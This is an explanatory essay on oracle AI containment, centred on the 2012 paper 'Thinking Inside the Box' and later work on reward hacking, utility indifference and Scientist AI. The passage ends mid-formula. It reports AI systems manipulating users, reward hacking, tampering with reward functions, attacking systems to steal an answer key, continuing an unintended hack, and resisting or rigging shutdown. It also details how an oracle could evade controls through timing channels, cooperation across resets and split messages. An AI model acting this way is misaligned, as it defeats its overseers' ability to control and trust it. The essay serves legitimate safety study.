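# "Thinking Inside the Box": Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on controlling an oracle AI

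## What an oracle is and why the authors expect it to be safer

*Thinking Inside the Box*, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, defines an oracle as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who all worked at the University of Oxford, reviewed and criticised ways people might control this hypothetical system. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

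The danger the authors had in mind comes from superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than humans at achieving goals by thinking. They see no strong reason to take human intelligence as an upper limit for machines, and a system well above it would have great power over the future. How it used that power would depend on its goals, which theorists usually describe with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number. For each action open to it, the AI estimates how probable each world would become, multiplies that probability by the world's number and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nothing in this procedure checks that the numbers match what the builders meant. Suppose a factory owner gives a superintelligence a utility function that counts only paperclips. People might switch the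 machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies and cities contain atoms that could become paperclips. A world without people would therefore score higher than a world with them, even though nobody asked for that and the machine has no hostility toward people.

Writers on superintelligence often compare the oracle with two other designs. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues its goals in the world on its own initiative. If someone wanted a cure for cancer, an oracle would describe a drug, and people would decide whether to make it. A genie would make the drug. A sovereign might start working on a cure before anyone asked. The oracle leaves the acting to humans, and the central question for Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom is whether an AI that would be unsafe if free could be safe as an oracle.

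The idea predates the 2012 paper by some years. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a forum about rationality and AI, credits Bostrom with the name. By December 2005 a contributor to the SL4 mailing list was calling an oracle Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in a message headed *Re: Passive AI*, replied that this "might be too strong", since he had no settled opinion. He liked how simple the goal looked. One could tell a machine to find the most accurate answer it can in five seconds, using specified circuits and sources, and to print ten pages. He thought that easier than telling it to remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", a rival proposal in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, and act on it. But somebody would first have to write safe rules against crude failures, such as a machine that turns the universe into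 computing hardware. Five years later Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, cited an upcoming paper called "Oracle AI" with the philosopher Toby Ord as a fourth author, though Ord's name is not on the 2012 paper.

### The machine the authors assume

The 2012 paper does not specify how to build an oracle, but its control methods depend on some assumptions about the design. The oracle must run on hardware confined to one place, such as a computer in a locked building, because operators could not contain a program that had spread across the internet. Operators must also be able to shut it down easily and reset it to an earlier saved state. They can then reset it after each answer, which erases anything it worked out for its own purposes while answering. Its background information must be kept in a separate, detachable store, so that operators don't have to teach it physics and history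 again after every reset. The oracle must be able to read this store but not change it, because it could otherwise leave notes there for itself to read after a reset.

Large language models meet this last condition only in part. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they serve as a read-only library. But the weights mix the model's knowledge with its way of reasoning, so operators cannot simply remove one and keep the other.

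### True answers that fail the asker

A confined oracle is useful only if its answers are good, and accurate answers are hard to get even from an oracle that isn't trying to deceive anyone. The answers must also be informative to humans, and the authors give two examples of true answers that aren't. Asked about an election, an oracle could produce a file listing how each of a hundred million people will vote, which contains the result but in a form where few readers would find it. A true answer can also mislead. If a man who never beat his wife is asked "have you stopped beating your wife?", "no" is correct, but most people who hear it will conclude that he still beats her.

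The authors suggest that the oracle report a probability. This helps with elections, where a forecast without one hides how close the race is. It does little for the trap question, because a "no" with 99 per cent confidence is as misleading as a plain "no". To avoid the trap, the oracle has to predict what the listener will conclude. To be accurate, it therefore needs a good model of human language and human readers, which is also much of what it would need to deceive them.

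### The argument for lower risk

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still expect an oracle to be safer, mainly because they consider accuracy and containment strictly simpler problems than making a general AI safe. Anyone who knew how to build a safe AI with free run of the world could tell it to stay in a box and answer truthfully, so solving the general problem would also solve the oracle problem. Confinement also gives the operators more tools, because most limits on what a system can do, say or learn depend on a box, and several methods of shaping its goals work better with one. An oracle also doesn't have to be general. One that knows only chemistry has less knowledge to use if it goes wrong than one that also knows politics and psychology, and the authors consider such narrow oracles safer still.

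These arguments suggest that an oracle is a simpler problem, but they don't show that it would be safe. The backwards comparison shows that the oracle problem is no harder than the general one, so it could still be nearly as hard. An oracle also has to understand what people mean, which is part of the general problem. Restricting an oracle to a narrow field makes it less useful, too. Bostrom wanted to ask an oracle how to build more ambitious AI safely, and a chemistry oracle couldn't tell him.

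Even an accurate, contained oracle can do great harm through the people who act on what it tells them. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that those who could question it would be very powerful, and that nobody should let a terrorist ask how best to destroy the world. He argued that an unwise user might ask something dangerous, but would presumably otherwise have built an unsafe world-changing AI outright. This is a fair point about whoever owns the first superintelligence, but a poor one about everyone the owner later gives access to, since most of them could not have built such an AI.

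### Does answering questions already take an agent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had proposed the extrapolated-volition scheme, argued against the oracle idea in 2008, disputing the assumption that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" isn't aware of pursuing a goal, but the answer requires a capable brain, a watch and a learned habit of turning the head. Correct answers to hard questions are a tiny fraction of possible outputs, so to find them a machine has to choose what to learn, which lines of reasoning to follow and perhaps how to improve its own code. Whether or not this counts as a goal, it is a powerful search for a narrow target, and such a search can lead to outcomes nobody foresaw. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a universe full of tiny users asking questions that take almost no effort to answer.

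Yudkowsky did not rule out an oracle, but he argued that one that behaved as people pictured it would need most of the theory behind a safe general AI, and that, given that theory, restricting the AI to answering questions would add little. His argument challenges the claim that an oracle is "strictly simpler". But a machine can search hard without planning to act on the outside world, as harmless chess programs do. An early reply to Yudkowsky proposed an even more passive system that keeps an enormous table of probabilities up to date and lets people read from it. Yudkowsky answered that if the system searches through arbitrary programs for good predictors, the best one it finds may itself contain an agent (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), and that if it searches less widely, it may be too weak to discover Newton's laws.

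A more recent version of the objection concerns the oracle's interactions with its users. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent. But they argue that an oracle that keeps interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. In their view, even if its only goal is to keep its future prediction errors low, it has an incentive to make events easier to predict and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. For example, an oracle asked about both sunrises and share prices would predict more accurately if its users stopped asking about share prices. Genewein and colleagues cite the 2012 paper in support.

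The argument works for a system that has reason to care about its errors over a whole series of questions, but it is much weaker for one that gains only from the current question, not from the effects of its answer. How well the argument applies therefore depends heavily on what the training rewards.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has based the most developed reply on that. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI: a world model that generates theories to explain data, joined to an inference machine that answers questions. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, divides agency into means of acting, goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.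 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed with a formal argument in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

The design centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate this, one gives every hypothesis about how the world works a starting weight, then adjusts the weight according to how well the hypothesis explains a fixed body of data. Before training, a separate process sorts the data into facts and reports. A direct measurement is entered as a fact. A claim by the Flat Earth Society is entered as a record that the Society made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The authors hope this will keep human drives out of the machine, because it would treat a text full of ambition or deceit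 as evidence about the text's author rather than as a pattern to copy.

Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no step may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what happens once people use its answers. Today's assistants are far from meeting this rule, because developers train them to please, which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes as training them to "care" about the consequences of their own outputs. The rule forbids reinforcement learning towards outcomes in the world, as well as less obvious forms of selection, such as keeping whichever saved version of the model made the fewest errors after release. Developers may still add later observations to the dataset for a future training run, as ordinary records. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them, so it would earn no credit for nudging users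 towards easy questions.

The July paper illustrates this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The Predictor's published forecast shifts the odds of each step, within limits. Left and right are otherwise mirror images, so a Predictor with no stake in the result must push the marker equally hard in opposite directions at positions 3 and −3. Such a Predictor cannot steer the marker to position 5 from every starting point, because that would take a push to the right at both 3 and −3. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, and the authors warn that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the situation has. They ask for the training process to be even-handed in this way, but a half-trained Predictor may well not be, because its errors can be lopsided.

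Bengio and colleagues write that work on oracles has tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, and they cite Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom as an example. They plan instead to train the AI inside the box, so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their description is slightly unfair to the 2012 paper, which also considers ways to shape what an oracle wants. Still, adjusting the utility function of an AI that already has one is different from training a system that never acquires one.

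Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. In use, a guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. The Predictor itself supplies the estimate, however, so one that underestimates harm often enough could let a disaster through. The authors sort all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training error and prove that, at every step of training,

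probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is a limit on how far training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because most of the argument is in the assumptions, which require both numbers to be small.

For R, the authors argue that a disaster would take many wrong answers that fit together. They imagine a guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot, with 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They acknowledge that the theorem does not assume independence, and the figure offers little reassurance, since a single misconception about what harms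 a vulnerable person could cause many of those mistakes at once. For C, they argue that training without any signal about consequences would not favor the few dangerous Predictors. This is also their answer to Yudkowsky's dilemma. They accept that an agent could arise inside the Predictor, but hold that it would have to reveal itself in the system's written explanations or sustain a rare, coordinated pattern of errors. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove it.

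The bound covers only harm from goals hidden in the Predictor. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, hostile queries, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of one. The wider safety argument assumes that the prior and dataset are neutral and that the ideal posterior would be safe enough behind its guardrail. The process for sorting facts from reports has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that the plan does not adequately address the consequences of success and will run into the same alignment failures as agents. This objection has some force because the bound excludes agents built on top of a Predictor, and a very good predictor is an obvious component for an agent.

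Leading laboratories have meanwhile built agents. Bengio and his co-authors observed in 2025 that the companies were concentrating on systems meant to plan and act across almost every task humans can perform. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to sustain this focus, since human oversight is slow and expensive. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals. In the short term, he plans to use the Predictor as a guardrail around them. It would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

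## Limiting what an oracle can do and say

Capability control means limiting what an AI can know, say or physically do. It does not rely on the AI having the right goals, so it might still protect people if the designers got those goals wrong.

### Physical isolation

The most basic control is physical confinement. The operators keep the oracle's hardware in one place, with no network connection and no manipulators, such as robot arms or machine tools. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call this reasonably easy. Engineers already know how to cut cables, block radio signals and lock doors, though they could not plan for a machine that exploited physics nobody yet understands.

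Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's rule is that such barriers should be simple and inert rather than clever. A concrete wall behaves the same way whatever the oracle computes, but an automated guard that looks for suspicious behaviour runs software that the oracle might learn to fool or take over.

Some software can be almost as unaffected by an AI's abilities as a wall is. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) give a machine-checked proof about the layer of ordinary code that carries an AI agent's requests to the outside world. The proof assumes that the AI may request any action, and shows that the layer lets through only what a fixed policy allows, so the result holds however capable the AI is. But it covers only effects that pass through that layer, and a bug in the operating system underneath could open another way out. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that had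 existed for nearly a decade. The proof also doesn't cover whether what the AI writes is true.

Many current AI agents work without strong confinement because their users want them to act on real systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unintended but continued, and one remarked that its peers were doing it.

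Even a perfect box has to let the oracle's answers out. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) therefore cites the 2012 paper for the point that isolating an AI as an oracle guarantees little if its goals conflict with its users' goals.

### Narrowing the channel

Throttling limits how much information each answer can contain. An answer picked from N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. A choice of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries up to about 1.58 bits, and a probability given to the nearest thousandth carries up to about 10. None of these can hold a blueprint, a computer program or a persuasive speech, since even a page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character.

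This limit applies to a single answer, and people with a hard problem will want to ask more than one question. Suppose chemists number 1,048,576 compounds and ask whether the best drug is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. After twenty yes/no answers, the oracle has picked one compound. If each question allows three answers, thirteen questions are enough. Throttling still slows long messages, which gives the operators time to notice something odd, but it cannot keep the oracle from choosing among a million possibilities if people keep asking.

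The count is also correct only if the oracle controls nothing except the answer. If it could choose which of a thousand seconds to reply in, the timing would carry another 10 bits. Operators can prevent this by releasing every answer on a fixed schedule.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom add that even repeated "undetermined" answers can steer people. Operators who keep getting that reply may drop a line of research, rephrase the question until it suits the oracle, or decide that the restrictions are too tight and allow longer answers. An oracle with a reason to want any of these outcomes could bring it about without giving a false or long answer.

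### Resetting after each answer

Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle after every answer. An oracle that remembered earlier conversations could spend months giving excellent advice to win its operators' trust, learn what they believed from their follow-up questions, and then use that trust and knowledge. It could also spread a plan over fifty answers that each looked harmless. The resets prevent each version of the oracle from knowing what the previous one started, and no version lasts long enough to benefit from a plan that takes months.

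The protection fails if the oracle values other systems like itself. Monday's version may then accept being erased as long as its answer helps Tuesday's version. The two would not need to communicate, because both start from the same saved state and each can predict the other's choices by considering what it would do in the same position. The operators also remember the earlier answers and act on them. If they later update the oracle's library with recent news, it will include the results of those answers.

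A reset offers no protection against a plan that needs only one answer.

### Virtual worlds

Operators could also limit what the AI knows by placing it in a simulated world and telling it nothing about the real one. They would watch what it did there and copy whatever was useful. This may work for technical questions. For example, engineers who want a better engine would need a simulation with accurate mechanics and materials, but it wouldn't need to include people. They could then build a real copy of the engine the AI built in the simulation.

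Social questions are much harder to handle this way. To find out how a city would respond to a new tax, the operators would have to fill the simulation with people who behave like real ones. Nobody can do that well, and if the operators succeeded, the AI could study the simulated people and learn how to manipulate real ones.

Even a purely technical simulation can leak information. Its tasks reveal what the builders care about, and flaws in the program may reveal that there are builders. The philosopher David Chalmers, cited in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), considered a simulated world that leaked nothing to be "impossible, or at least pointless", because people could learn nothing from it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise against virtual worlds for now. A simulated world is far from a simple, inert barrier, since it is an enormous program that has to work without serious flaws.

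### Choosing the questions

The operators also decide what to ask. "Thinking Inside the Box" recommends narrow questions whose answers people can check and, if necessary, reverse. A question about how to improve a bulldozer can meet these conditions. Engineers can read the design, build one machine, test it in an empty field and go back to the old model if the new one is worse. A plan to reorganise a national economy meets none of the conditions, because it affects every part of the economy and its results take decades to judge, by which time nobody can restore the old system.

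The paper also proposes that the operators publish a list of questions in advance and require a nine-tenths majority for decisions about what to ask. Publishing the list lets outsiders object before any harm is done, and the oracle cannot influence a list written before it was switched on. The majority rule stops an operator who is curious, greedy or persuaded by the oracle from changing the questions alone.

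These rules are easy to adopt and would help with almost any design. But they work only as long as the people in charge follow them, and an emergency would pressure everyone to ask questions that are not on the list. They also exclude many of the questions people would most want a superintelligence to answer, since human experts could often have settled a question with an easily checked answer if given more time.

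### The low-bandwidth oracle

Throttling in its original form limits the number of bits an oracle can send, regardless of what the messages would do. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed it into a more exact design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. Their deliberately pessimistic model assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one of the messages it could send would lead people to release it. Any competent oracle in this position would send that message. The design removes this option by making the oracle choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. If nobody can inspect every answer, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

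The oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an episodic reward. It limits the oracle's motives to a single answer, roughly as Ord's reset limits its memory.

One of their examples is a list of companies, with the implied question of which company's shares will do best over the next week. If there are N companies and the chosen one finishes in place r, the reward is

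(N − r) ÷ (N − 1).

The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The same approach can handle vaguer questions. To learn which research project on a list to fund, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. That judgement can be entirely subjective, provided the oracle knows its judges well enough to predict it.

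A weakness of this last example is that the reward depends on everything that happens before the episode ends. A research project may take years, so the oracle could have a stake in years of events even though it gave only one answer.

People also read the answer before the result is known, so the oracle may earn its reward by changing the result. If investors buy the shares it names, for example, their price rises. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes the general problem that a predictor scored on what happens can pick whichever self-fulfilling answer suits it. To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle replies. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with the problem by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

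The short list has the same problem as twenty questions, because short answers can combine into a longer message. Suppose the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits, which allows 32 different messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. If they can check the first half by itself, they can run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles are waiting for the same reward, and each can supply half of a dangerous message. The designers would then have approved each set of 32 messages without approving the 1,024 combinations.

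Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions break down into parts that people can verify one at a time. This is a severe restriction, because people can't tell whether a drug works from the first 5 bits of its code number. The design is strongest when the list is short and people might reasonably have chosen any item on it anyway, such as a list of 32 research projects that a committee has already approved.

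### Can any procedure certify that a program is safe?

All these controls require someone to judge what is safe. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no general procedure can make that judgement. They build on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

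The argument takes three steps:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could take any program and input and always report correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. Running T harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when T finishes.
3. Give the new program to the checker. Its verdict reveals whether T finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

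To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that containment is "incomputable". Their definition of containment is strict, because the control must stop the machine if it would do harm and otherwise let it run. A box that never opens stops all harm but fails this definition, because it also blocks harmless behaviour. The theorem rules out a control that judges every program correctly, but leaves open a cautious one that also blocks many harmless programs.

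Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes the result more precise. For a simple ban on some operation, anyone who watches a program long enough will catch a violation if there is one, but no checking procedure can clear every safe program. His example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when no such number exists. That claim, Goldbach's conjecture, was unproved when he wrote. The program passed all his tests, which ran for up to a million steps. A time limit makes every such rule checkable in principle, but a checker that is never wrong must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some built to defeat the checker, he found that the difficulty came from the latter and was not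 typical.

The theorem also has little bearing on any one program. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk point out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. They add that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted programs as too weak for problems such as epidemics and climate change, but a system can be very capable without running every program it might encounter. Großmann, who is pessimistic about general guarantees, also accepts that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

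Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe how a restricted system's outputs could be guaranteed to be acceptable. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its inputs have a fixed length, people could in principle test every one, although inputs of just 100 bits would require more than 10³⁰ tests. It takes less computation to run a second program, a judge, on each output and replace anything it rejects with a default answer known to be acceptable. The guarantee then holds whatever the network computes, provided the network always finishes.

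The low-bandwidth oracle works in much the same way. Its operators have to decide whether any of, say, 32 messages would be dangerous to release, which the halting problem does not prevent. They do not have to predict what a superintelligent program will do inside the box. They could still misjudge how people would react to one of the messages. Longer answers would require a judge that can tell whether a paragraph will mislead its readers, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this judge is the main practical difficulty.

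## Shaping what an oracle wants

Limits on what an oracle can do and say don't change its goals. If it would gain from getting out, its operators have to block every route, including ones they haven't thought of but a much better planner might find. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore also consider motivational control, which means shaping what the oracle wants so that it does not try to cause harm. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, compares restraining a system without changing its goals to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when a sensible engineer would redesign the toaster.

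The 2012 paper discusses explicit rules, training with rewards, and changes to the oracle's utility function.

### Rules

An obvious rule is "stay in the box". Even though it doesn't mention human values, a programmer would still have to define every part of it. "The oracle" could mean the hardware, the running program or any copy of the program. If the oracle writes software that its operators run elsewhere, the programmer has to decide whether that counts as part of the oracle leaving. The box moves through space with the Earth, so fixed coordinates won't identify it. The rule also needs a definition of time, because an oracle that stays inside today could start something that builds its successor next year.

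Programmers would write these definitions in terms of the physics they know, and a superintelligence might discover better physics. A square drawn on paper encloses a dot on the page, but it can't hold a pencil tip that can lift off the paper. Similarly, walls that close off three dimensions might not close off a fourth, if the oracle found one. It could then leave without breaking the rule as written.

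Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest having the oracle shut down if its picture of the world changes, so that the operators can rewrite the definitions before restarting it. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the oracle much less useful to physicists, and somebody still has to specify in advance which changes count.

### Training with rewards

Operators could avoid writing definitions by rewarding the oracle for good answers and letting it learn what they want. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn that it may generalise wrongly. On every question whose answer the operators know, an oracle that aims to tell the truth earns the same reward as one that aims to say what the operators believe. The two would give different answers on the questions people most need an oracle for. The oracle may also learn to value the reward itself, and could then get more of it by seizing its source,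 whether that is a button, a computer or the person in charge of either.

Developers now train their leading models largely with rewards from human ratings or automatic graders. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that as developers turned to this method for complex tasks such as programming, they began to encounter "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the tendency of recent OpenAI chat models to flatter users as an example.

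Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether such training teaches a model to follow its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders as rewarding a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, as preferring the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The models often changed their style to match the grader's supposed preference, which a model that ignored the grader would not do. This effect tended to grow from early to late in the run. It stayed near zero when the documents gave the opposing preferences to two other authorities.

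In a separate test, a late version was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. The request appeared next to a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

The fear that an AI will seize the source of its reward also has some experimental support. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a large Anthropic model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it attacked other computer systems to steal an answer key. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task. That last result is mildly encouraging for oracles, whose designers want them to care only about the current answer, although such an oracle could still attack its grader.

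### Stand-in goals and short horizons

Designers who write the utility function themselves could use an existing measure, such as the Dow Jones share index, as a proxy for prosperity. But a superintelligence could raise the index without making anyone better off, for example by corrupting the computers that calculate it or causing runaway inflation.

A high discount rate would make an oracle value later rewards much less than immediate ones. If a reward's value halved with each day of delay, a reward 30 days away would be worth about a billionth of its value today, so a slow plan to escape would rarely be worthwhile. But a plan that worked within an hour would keep almost all of its value, and the oracle would give almost no weight to any disaster its answer caused a month later.

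### Utility indifference

The paper's most precise proposal is calculated indifference, now usually called utility indifference. It changes an AI's utility function so that the AI values two outcomes of an event equally and gains nothing by influencing which one occurs. The designers don't have to understand the rest of the AI's goals, which makes the method attractive for a system whose goals are too complicated to check.

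Armstrong derived utility indifference in 2010 from a story about an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if it turns against humanity. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong wanted one that did not care whether the explosives went off, so it would have no reason to disarm them before rebelling.

Let X be an event with two possible outcomes, 1 and 0, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the event and call this group E. The event divides E into E1, where X = 1, and E0, where X = 0. Let u be the AI's original utility function, and let U(E1) and U(E0) be the average utility in each part, weighted by the probability of each world. The new utility function, v, is

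v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) in worlds where X = 1,

v = u in all other worlds, including those where the event never takes place.

The average of u over E1 is U(E1), by definition. Subtracting U(E1) therefore makes the average zero, and adding U(E0) makes it equal to the average over E0. Both outcomes are now worth U(E0) on average, so the AI gains nothing by making either one more likely.

Suppose U(E1) = 0 and U(E0) = 10, and the explosives have an even chance of going off. Under u, the AI's expected utility is 5. Cutting the chance of an explosion to one in ten would raise it to 9, so the AI would give up as much as 4 units of utility to interfere with the detonator. Under v, every world with an explosion gets a bonus of 10, so the AI's expected utility is 10 whatever the odds, and it would gain nothing by interfering. The bonus is the same for every world in E1, so the AI's preferences among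 those worlds don't change. For example, two equally likely worlds with utilities of −2 and 2 under u would have utilities of 8 and 12 under v.

The 2012 paper applies this to an oracle by making it indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer. X = 1 means people read the answer, and X = 0 means a machine erases it unread. The oracle writes its answer before the event, so the answer is part of the shared history and gets its own correction. Suppose an honest answer is worth 10 to the oracle whether or not anyone reads it, and a manipulative answer is worth 9 unread but 1,000 if people read it and do what the oracle wants. If people read 99 answers in 100, the manipulative answer is worth about 990 under u. Under v, the correction subtracts 1,000 and adds 9, which leaves the manipulative answer worth 9, so the oracle gives the honest answer, in effect choosing as if nobody would read it.

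Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom regard this indifference as stable. An AI that maximises v would judge any change to its goals by v, so it would normally have no reason to undo the correction. Two years earlier, Armstrong had been more careful. He thought an AI redesigning itself would usually keep the correction, but wrote that this was "not automatically true". The AI might, for instance, adopt a utility function that gave rebellion a higher value in worlds the correction doesn't affect, those where the event never takes place. His warning matters less for an oracle that operators reset after every answer than for one that rewrites its own code.

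### What indifference leaves out

An AI that does not resist shutdown may still let its shutdown mechanism decay. Soares and colleagues examined a version of indifference in which the event is a person pressing a shutdown button, and proved that the agent will not give up any utility, however little, to make the things it builds obey the button.

Their example is an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If nobody presses the button, machinery with a working stop command might be worth 99 to the agent, and machinery without one 100, because it takes less time to program. If somebody presses the button, the first design would be worth 50 and the second, which keeps digging, −1,000. The correction raises the 50 to 99 and the −1,000 to 100. The agent therefore prefers the machinery that cannot stop, even if it expects someone to press the button.

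People may ask an oracle to design software or machines. Under this version of indifference, the oracle would have no reason to include a stop command that made the design even slightly worse by the oracle's own standards.

The same version also rewards the agent for rigging its shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected payoff is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction makes the pressed case worth as much as the unpressed case, so the agent now expects 10. It behaves as though pressing the button could prevent tails. Armstrong's quantum measurement would block this trick if the agent could not influence the result, but a button that people can press is easier to exploit.

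Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains why with another coin. If an agent's reward is the same whatever it does when the coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief". Designers want it in an oracle that should ignore its readers, although it is a fault in an agent that should take shutdown seriously.

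Later researchers have repaired some of these faults. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe causal indifference, a method that evaluates the agent's plans as if something outside its control had fixed the shutdown instruction. The agent then has a reason to prepare for both possible instructions and to avoid building machines that ignore them. It still has no reason to ensure that the person giving the instruction is well informed. Carey and Everitt concluded that no existing algorithm made a system accept correction in every plausible toy example.

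A newer approach ranks shutdown above the task instead of balancing the two. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the agent several utility functions in strict order, with the task last. One of the higher functions covers keeping the shutdown button working, so no gain on the task can compensate for breaking it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as provably meeting criteria for accepting correction. The ranking would deal directly with the machinery example if the designers could define a working button in terms that cover everything the agent builds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for modifying any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates.

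Such safeguards can reduce performance. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In one simple game, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. The neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long games, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad also argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown needs stronger assumptions than its supporters have defended, so the safeguard may not justify the lost performance. An oracle would lose less than most agents, since its operators already plan to stop it after each answer.

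### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a way to give an oracle that ignores its readers a reason to be accurate. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only in the rare cases when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally triggers an erasure, which hides the answer from people. An automatic system then waits for the actual outcome and scores the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer.

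If F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer and E now stands for erasure, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

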